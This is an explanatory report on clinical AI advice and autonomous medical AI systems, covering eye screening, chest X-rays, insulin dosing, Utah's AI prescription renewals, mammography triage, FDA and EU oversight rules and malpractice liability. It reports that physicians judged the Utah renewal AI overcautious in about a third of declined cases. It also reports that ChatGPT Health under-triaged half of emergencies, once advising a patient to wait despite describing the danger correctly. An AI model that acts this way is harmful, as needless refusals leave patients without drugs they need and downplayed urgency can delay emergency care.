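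### What makes advice acceptable to clinicians

Advice has to be acceptable to the clinician as well as the patient, because it has no effect unless the clinician acts on it. Clinicians may have good reasons to refuse, but their reluctance is not always in the patient's interest. A doctor who gives antibiotics at a 5% chance of pneumonia because she fears being blamed for a missed case is counting harm to herself when she sets the patient's treatment threshold. As with the kidney alerts, clinicians' acceptance of advice is a poor guide to whether it is good.

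Clinicians can reasonably demand a reason they can check. If a system reports "high risk because of kidney failure" instead of only a score, a doctor can compare the reason with what she knows about the patient and notice that the blood sample belonged to someone else. The reason has to be checkable as well as persuasive, since citations misled some of the physicians who used CORA. When a recommendation depends on values, the reasons should include the ratio of harm to benefit it assumes. The violinist's doctor could then see at once that a recommendation assuming a ratio of 1 to 9 was not meant for this patient.

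Advice also has to fit the clinician's duties. She has to explain the options to the patient and obtain consent, and the law may require her to review the software's output herself. She can't do these things properly if she doesn't know what the software's ranking is based on. Her duties may also conflict with advice that is good for patients on average. For example, a system might recommend keeping the last intensive care bed free for someone more likely to survive, but the doctor is responsible for the patient she already has. The hospital should settle such conflicts through an open policy rather than through how the software calculates its scores.

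Finally, the advice has to be feasible. A clinical officer in Nairobi can't act on a recommendation for a test the patient can't afford, however accurate it is. There also has to be enough time to produce the advice. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing proposals for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and uses intensive care for severe brain injuries as its example. A family there may have to decide within days, but someone would first have to find the patient's emails, get permission to use them and train the model. Manz and colleagues asked much less of their clinicians, who received a list of up to six names before each week's appointments and could remove any patient for whom the conversation seemed wrong.

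## Where do systems already act without a clinician?

An autonomous system acts before any clinician can step in, whereas the clinicians in the Pennsylvania trial could remove patients from the software's list. Emanuel and his co-authors expect such systems to run whole workflows by 2030, but those in use in 2026 do much smaller tasks, such as grading a photograph of the eye or adjusting an insulin dose.

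### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment prevents much of the blindness it can cause. But *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* reports that only half of people with poorly controlled diabetes get screened, partly because screening usually means a trip to an eye specialist.

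In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any branch of medicine. A trained staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether there is more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others wait for their next screening.

The FDA relied on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set in advance, although the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%. It could grade the images of 96.1% of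 patients.

About 24% of the participants had the disease. At that rate, among 1,000 patients with usable images, the software would correctly refer about 208, refer 71 unnecessarily and wrongly clear 30. Missing 30 cases would be a poor result if every patient could see a specialist, but a good one where half would otherwise go unchecked. Retinopathy also usually worsens slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to detect missed cases.

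IDx-DR's results in routine care have depended on how the disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded the images on two scales. The software's sensitivity was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was only 62% to 64%, though it may still have referred many of these patients with a milder diagnosis.

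The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes a hospital in Germany trying it on inpatients. A second autonomous system, EyeArt, followed in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports that it has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%. These figures measure how well the software grades eyes, but saving patients' sight also depends on those with a positive result getting to a specialist.

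### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports chest X-rays by itself when it finds no abnormality, and a radiologist reads the rest. Oxipit claims a sensitivity of 99% for abnormal X-rays.

An independent Danish test, published by Louis Plesner and colleagues in 2023, supported that claim. Of 1,529 patients at four hospitals, 1,100 had an abnormal X-ray, and ChestLink passed 1,090 of these (99.1%) to a radiologist. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their reading. It also cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, so 1 in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong.

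The share is that high because nearly three quarters of these patients had something abnormal. If only 18% of 1,000 patients did, the same error rates would produce about 230 correct "normal" reports and fewer than 2 wrong ones, or about 1 error in 140 reports. The software would then take over nearly a quarter of the reading. ChestLink is therefore safer and more useful among outpatients than on a hospital ward.

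Oxipit also sells ChestEye, which suggests findings to a radiologist. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* says it can detect 75 conditions that cover 90% of diagnoses. But *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested it on 1,470 patients, nearly all outpatients, and found that it marked 93 of 263 abnormal X-rays as clear and detected only 29 of 116 enlarged hearts. ChestLink's results should be better because it clears an X-ray only when its confidence is very high, but the comparison shows how much a hospital depends on the choice of cut-off.

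Some programs weren't designed to recognise a normal X-ray. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* used software from another company that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. The researchers had to create a "normality" score by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. The software also didn't use earlier X-rays, which a radiologist would check to tell whether the 78-year-old woman's scarring was old or new.

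European certification hasn't settled whether hospitals should use such systems. In April 2026, Nash, Vaz and colleagues were still asking, in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, whether the UK could remove humans from the process.

### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it until their blood sugar is under control. This can take months if each change needs an appointment. UpDoc, an app the FDA cleared in December 2025, adjusts the dose between appointments.

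A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that the patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or connects a glucose meter, and an app calculates the next dose. The clinician also sets instructions for blood sugar that is too high or too low, and can follow the patient's data through a web portal.

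Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 10 units a day, with a maximum of 40. Every three days, the app averages the last three morning readings and adds 2 units if the average is above 130. The dose could rise from 10 to 40 units in 45 days without anyone approving the individual increases. But the app can't exceed 40 units, switch to another drug or lower the target.

UpDoc uses an LLM only for the conversation. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm sets the dose, so the same readings always lead to the same dose. This avoids the inconsistency that Llama 2 showed when researchers changed the order of a patient's test results. But the LLM can still get a reading wrong. If the three readings are 115, 125 and 125, the average is 122 and the dose stays the same. If the LLM records "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes 133 and the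 dose goes up by 2 units. A meter that sends its readings directly to the app removes this risk.

There is little evidence on UpDoc itself. The FDA's summary lists tests of the software and of whether people could use it safely, but no clinical study, because the company only had to show that the app was similar enough to an older one. The 2023 trial of voice-based insulin adjustment makes it plausible that patients will reach the right dose sooner with UpDoc. The company announced the clearance and pilots at Cleveland Clinic and two other US health systems in June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*.

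Insulin pumps already go further for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. According to the FDA, the software in one pump, the iLet, sets every dose and commands the pump to deliver it. The user only announces meals and can describe them as small, medium or large. A sensor under the skin makes this safer because it keeps measuring blood sugar and the software can reduce or suspend the insulin in response, whereas UpDoc has to wait for the next reading.

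### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has given software a much wider task. Under a 12-month agreement that relaxes the state's licensing rules, a company called Doctronic has been using AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a drug or change a dose. A renewal works like this:

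1. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the bottle or its label.
2. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician if anything is unclear. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

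Physicians must approve the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. They check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a sample of 5% to 10% each month. With 192 drugs, 250 patients is little more than one per drug. Even if physicians found no serious errors among those patients, the true rate of serious errors could be about 1.2%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported at the launch that physicians would check 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would be a much better test, but the agreement requires advance approval only for the first 250 patients across all drugs.

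Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

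Out of 100 requests, the AI would renew 72, including about 2 that neither physician would have approved on the information available. It would also pass about 9 to a physician needlessly. The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the figure. The physicians also work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Most importantly, agreement between a physician and the AI doesn't show that the patient was better off with the drug.

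Both may be missing the same facts. Furosemide, a common diuretic, is on the list. If the 78-year-old woman asked for more of it, Surescripts would show when she had collected her tablets, but not that she had been skipping them or that last week's blood test showed her kidneys getting worse. The AI asks about such things, but it relies on her to know the answers and mention them. The state office acknowledges this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) and adds that a full medical record helps most with long-term conditions.

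The office nevertheless decided to encourage, but not require, access to patients' records. It points out that doctors often approve renewals in batches with little review, and that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so some have no recent record to share. These are good reasons to compare the AI with ordinary renewals instead of ideal ones. The office also argues that the list leaves out drugs that need regular laboratory tests, but in the same memorandum it proposes blood tests for patients on four drugs that were on the list, chlorthalidone (another diuretic) and three drugs that prevent clots.

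It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state has since removed it, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet relaying an Associated Press report. The company and several physicians and pharmacists had already reviewed the original list, so the people who set the limits made the error, and an AI that followed its instructions perfectly would have kept renewing the drug.

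On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the project only after it started, called for its immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving each renewal. That is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but not to move on to the next one.

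In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automatic refills in Utah, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare found physicians still reviewing every case in August. The project is therefore evidence about a supervised AI. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says there is no robust evidence of benefit yet. The main hope is that fewer people will run out of the drugs they need.

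### Choosing how many radiologists read a mammogram

Software can also act alone on part of a task. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI's score determined whether a second radiologist read a woman's mammogram, but the AI could not clear her by itself.

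The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The first group needed 44% fewer readings, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

Using fewer readers risks missing cancers that then appear before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted these "interval cancers" for up to two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates' *AI-assisted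 mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Headlines about 12% fewer interval cancers go beyond that finding, because the difference was between about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which could easily arise by chance. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but those numbers are smaller still.

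The higher sensitivity, together with the number of interval cancers, implies that screening found about 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Most of the other extra cancers were probably growing slowly. Finding them early may save some lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which.

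Even so, MASAI provides the best evidence for any system here, because it randomised patients and followed them to see which cancers had been missed. It supports letting AI decide who gets a second reader, but it doesn't show that AI could also replace the first reader, as CoDoC would for most mammograms.

### Telling patients how urgently they need care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It answers questions from the public, including whether a symptom needs an ambulance or can wait, and no clinician checks the answer before the patient acts on it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent test of ChatGPT Health's safety.

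*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the software on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender and whether the symptoms had been played down. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was on a four-level scale. The software recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also recommended too much care in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did better on cases between those two levels of urgency.

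ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but missed others that were still developing. Digital Health Insights describes a patient with signs of early respiratory failure, to whom it explained the danger correctly and then gave the advice to wait. If the 78-year-old woman had asked it about her breathing before she came to hospital, she might have got an accurate description of her condition and stayed at home.

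When symptoms were played down in a case, the odds of ChatGPT giving less urgent advice were 11.7 times higher, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If ChatGPT would otherwise give less urgent advice to 10% of such patients, this would raise the share to about 57%. Frightened patients and their relatives often play down symptoms, but a triage nurse can look at the patient, or at least hear how short of breath she is.

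The test's 960 answers came from only 60 cases, so the percentages are less certain than they look. The cases were invented, and nobody compared the advice with what people would have done without it, though some would have waited to seek care anyway. OpenAI may also have improved the software since. At the time of the test, it had not yet released the tool in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

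### Conditions for acting alone

Autonomy seems safer when the task is narrow, the input is standard, somebody can check the outcome, the action can be reversed, and a clinician is easy to reach.

| | Task | Input | Check on the outcome | If it is wrong | Route to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | One eye disease | Photographs by trained staff | Specialist's examination of positives | Usually time to correct at the next screening | Referral |
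| ChestLink | Any abnormality on a chest X-ray | X-ray | Second reading by a radiologist | Depends on what it missed | Radiologist reads the rest |
| UpDoc | Insulin dose | Blood sugar, sometimes spoken | Next reading | Usually correctable, but very low blood sugar can kill | Clinician's instructions and portal |
| Utah renewals | Yes or no for 192 drugs | Patient's answers and dispensing record | So far, mainly physicians' agreement | Depends on the drug | Physician takes unclear cases |
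| MASAI | Number of readers | Mammogram | Interval cancers | A missed cancer can grow | Radiologist reads every image |
| ChatGPT Health | Any symptom | User's own words | None built in | Sometimes too late | Only if the user seeks care |

Companies and regulators mostly tried autonomy where they already expected it to be safe, so these cases can't prove that all five conditions are necessary. But the failures help show how much each condition matters.

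A task can be broader than it looks. "Is this X-ray normal?" has a yes-or-no answer, but answering yes means ruling out every disease the image could show. ChestEye did this badly on ordinary X-rays, so standard input alone wasn't enough for good performance. Renewing a prescription is also a single decision, but a patient taking flecainide needs to be asked different questions from one taking vitamin D, which is on the same list.

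Standard input matters most when a person could change the answer by describing the same illness differently. Reassuring remarks like those from a relative strongly affected ChatGPT Health's advice, but they can't alter a photograph of the retina. UpDoc falls in between because patients can report their readings in conversation, but the dose depends on numbers.

Checking the outcome is only useful if it happens soon enough to prevent harm. A patient adjusting her insulin gets another reading the next day, while counting the missed cancers in MASAI took two years. The wait was acceptable because a radiologist was still reading every mammogram. In Utah, physicians can quickly say whether they agree with a renewal, but they may not learn for weeks that a patient is slowly bleeding because of a blood thinner.

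Reversibility therefore depends on timing as well as on the action itself. A wrong renewal is easy to reverse before the patient bleeds, and a wrong refusal is easy to reverse before the patient, left without the drug, has a stroke. So sending a case to a physician is safe only if the physician can answer before the tablets run out.

In the respiratory case, ChatGPT Health described the danger but wrongly advised waiting, even though an emergency department was available. Being able to refer patients to a clinician protects them only if the software does so when it should, or if someone else can refer them. In Utah, a pharmacist can question a renewal that the AI has approved as safe, but a patient at home with ChatGPT Health may have nobody to question its advice.

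## What does the law require when clinician and system disagree?

Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act specifies whose judgement should prevail when a doctor rejects an AI's advice. Legislators have instead regulated the companies that sell the software and reserved a few kinds of decision for licensed professionals. Courts deal with other disagreements through malpractice cases, after a patient is harmed.

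### The US test for decision support

In December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a guideline.
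3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device. Hospitals can still use it, but the company may first have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The Michigan model for respiratory failure fails the first condition because it analyzes X-rays. A program that used the radiologist's written report instead could meet that condition.

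The fourth condition matters most for disagreements, because a doctor can't sensibly reject advice without knowing its basis. The FDA recommends that the company explain in plain language which patients the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the company developed and tested it, and on whom. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected values.

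Two of the FDA's examples show which programs it considers devices. One program lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline it follows, and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, so the FDA does not consider it a device. Another ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The FDA considers this program a device because the doctor can't get the full study reports or see which studies had patients most like hers, and so can't check whether the evidence is relevant to her patient.

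Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if it gives a full explanation for the alarm. So would be software that provided much of the advice a doctor might want in the first hour with the 78-year-old woman.

Under this test, if a clinician can review the software's advice, the company doesn't have to prove to the FDA that the software is accurate before selling it. Experiments with wrong advice suggest that clinicians often miss errors they were able to check, which weakens the case for accepting review in place of proof. The FDA warns about automation bias and says it gets worse when decisions are urgent. Yet whether software meets the test depends on what the company intends and displays. The FDA suggests testing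 with users only "in some cases", and it does not ask companies to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

### What the 2026 revision changed

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and made a small correction on 29 January. The guidance describes how the FDA interprets the law and is not itself binding.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA took the view that such software was a device because it did not offer a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA has kept this interpretation but will no longer enforce it where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider,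 based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington points out, so companies must decide when a single recommendation is enough. This is easy when a guideline names one drug, but harder when the right choice depends on the patient's values, as it did for the mother and the violinist.

The revision also moved the rule about urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, which makes little practical difference. An article in the National Law Review noted that some of the old wording remained under the third condition, perhaps by oversight, and the January correction deleted two of these references. The FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", but its examples give some idea of what it means. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems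 from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

The guidance mentions AI as one method a company might describe, but doesn't explain how an LLM could meet the fourth condition. An LLM can cite a guideline, but its written explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a proposal to judge risk by how independently the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how professional bodies assess clinicians, followed by confirmation in clinical use. This would rely more on the software's measured performance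 and less on someone catching its mistakes.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a more direct rule about oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an independent body has to assess before sale. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the company must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

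- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital policy forbidding doctors to depart from the system's advice would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

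Stopping a medical system safely can be complicated. If an insulin pump stops, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours, so a safe state might be one in which the pump delivers a fixed background dose. Turning off a program that sorts X-rays is safe only if radiologists are available to read the backlog.

Article 14 lets people reject an output but does not require anyone to approve each one, unless the software identifies people from their faces or other physical features. In that case, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, apart from some police and border uses. Diagnoses have no comparable requirement, so an autonomous system such as ChestLink could comply without a radiologist reading every X-ray, provided that staff can monitor it, understand its limits and stop it.

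The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies supplying AI and does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. A company can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't control how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. Awareness may not help much, since faulty advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial.

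These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original date was a year earlier. The requirements will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for sorting emergency patients by urgency, from 2 December 2027.

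The requirements may also change before they apply. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the amendment lets the Commission limit some of them where the medical device rules already protect patients at least as well, and the Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although stricter terms apply to systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged product from early 2028 without Article 14 ever applying to it.

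### Decisions reserved for professionals

Some laws go further and bar software from making certain decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law also prohibits software from basing its determination solely on data about a group, which makes relevance to the individual patient a legal requirement.

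SB 1120 still lets software approve care without a human and recommend denials to a physician. It sets no minimum time for the physician's review. It also doesn't apply to everyone in California, since federal law largely keeps states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

Federal rules are similar for Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 or over. Since January 2024, these insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care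 in a nursing facility, but can't stop paying just because the predicted number of days has passed. The patient's condition must be reassessed first. The insurer may still use the prediction as a starting point, which may influence the reviewer's decision.

An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise psychotherapy in the state and bars companies from offering it through AI. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

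The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. How it applies is much less clear when somebody tells a general-purpose chatbot about their depression and the chatbot responds as a therapist might. The company can say that it never offered therapy. The law may therefore remove products designed for therapy, some of which their makers have tested, while people keep using chatbots not designed for it.

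### Following, rejecting and ignoring advice

When a patient sues for malpractice in the United States, the usual question is whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and whether falling short of it caused the harm. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in *JAMA* how this would apply to AI. They assumed that the advice could be for standard or unusual care, that it could be right or wrong, and that the doctor could follow or reject it. In four of the eight combinations, the patient comes to harm:

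| Advice | Doctor's response | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Standard care, right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | Rejects it | No |

In this analysis, the doctor is safe from liability whenever she gives standard care, whatever the software recommends. She therefore has little reason to accept advice that differs from standard care, even though that is the advice with which a good system could help most.

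A doctor who doesn't consult the system at all is in the same position as long as consulting one isn't part of standard care. Courts don't always wait for a profession to change its standards. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument about a cheap, accurate program that a hospital had chosen not to use.

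There are few legal precedents for AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four short accounts of a physician who received treatment advice from an AI. The AI recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every account. Participants judged a physician more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the physician in the same way. Ordinary people therefore seem to treat an AI's recommendation as evidence of what a reasonable doctor would do, whereas the analysis in *JAMA* did not.

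### The mock trials in radiology

In November 2026, Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported that mock jurors are harsher on radiologists who disagree with AI. The main figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues had published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They randomly assigned 1,334 adults to different versions of a malpractice case. In about half of the versions, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the others, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. These are the shares of participants who sided with the patient:

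| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and participants learned how often its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist clearly fared worst when she rejected correct advice from the AI. Compared with no AI, this raised the share of people siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When she agreed with an AI that was also wrong, the share fell by only 6 and 2 points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 130 people in each group.

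A radiologist concerned only with avoiding lawsuits might prefer not to have the AI. But the experiment didn't include a case in which the radiologist had access to an AI and chose not to use it, and jurors might judge her just as harshly for that.

Information about the AI's errors helped a great deal in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the difference of about 6 points could be due to chance. It makes sense for jurors to consider this information, because a radiologist has good reason to dismiss an alarm from a system that raises many false ones. If most of an AI's alarms are false, a court that hears only about the one she wrongly dismissed gets a misleading picture of her judgement.

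Lawsuits select cases in the same way. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear, and 4 of those patients have a bleed. If she dismisses all the flags, she is right about 96 patients, who have no reason to sue. The 4 patients with a bleed do, and the hospital's records show that the AI was right about each of them. She can protect herself by ordering another scan for all 100, although 96 don't need one. Bernstein told Bettelheim he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine.

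Participants in these experiments decided alone after reading a summary, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates, and many claims never reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way jurors would react than of how often radiologists would lose.

Bettelheim also reports a later study by Bernstein's group, in which prospective jurors were more likely to think that a doctor had met her duty of care if she had double-checked the AI's results. Doctors who have time to double-check can therefore protect themselves better that way than by always agreeing with the AI.

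### Who else could pay

Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because physicians appear to control how the technology is used. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims in Britain, that doctors could face allegations of negligence for rejecting good advice and become a "liability sink" for following bad advice. Part of the reason is that courts in England and Wales have held that stand-alone software is not a "product" under the law that makes manufacturers pay for defects without proof of negligence. The EU has revised its own law to treat software sold from December 2026 as a product.

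The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 to lobby for laws that protect physicians who don't use an AI tool or who decline its advice, and that make vendors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Moving liability to vendors makes sense for errors that only a vendor could have found, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. But full protection for declining advice would also cover a doctor who ignored a correct warning without reading it.

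### Review or a signature?

Laws that require a professional's decision depend on the professional actually making one. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that flagged claims for tests and treatments that did not match an approved list of diagnoses. Company doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for common procedures and did not use AI.

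A doctor who worked this way under SB 1120 would be breaking the law, because she could not have considered the patient's history. But a regulator who checks only whether a licensed doctor signed each denial would not detect the violation. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. If one doctor signs them all and another studies each case and reverses 70 of the wrong ones, both would pass that check.

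To tell whether reviewers are checking the software's output, regulators could require insurers and hospitals to record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reverse the software. Neither number is enough by itself, since a slow reviewer can still be wrong. A better test would be to slip in cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. None of the laws described here explicitly requires this.

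### The case for and against mandatory review

The best argument for mandatory review is that a doctor can obtain information the software lacks, by telephoning the treating clinician or examining the patient, and can be made to explain her decision. Review also protects patients from an insurer's conflict of interest. An insurer saves money on every wrong denial, so it may be slow to correct software that produces them. California's rule addresses this conflict with fairly little extra work, because software can still approve care at once and doctors review only the denials.

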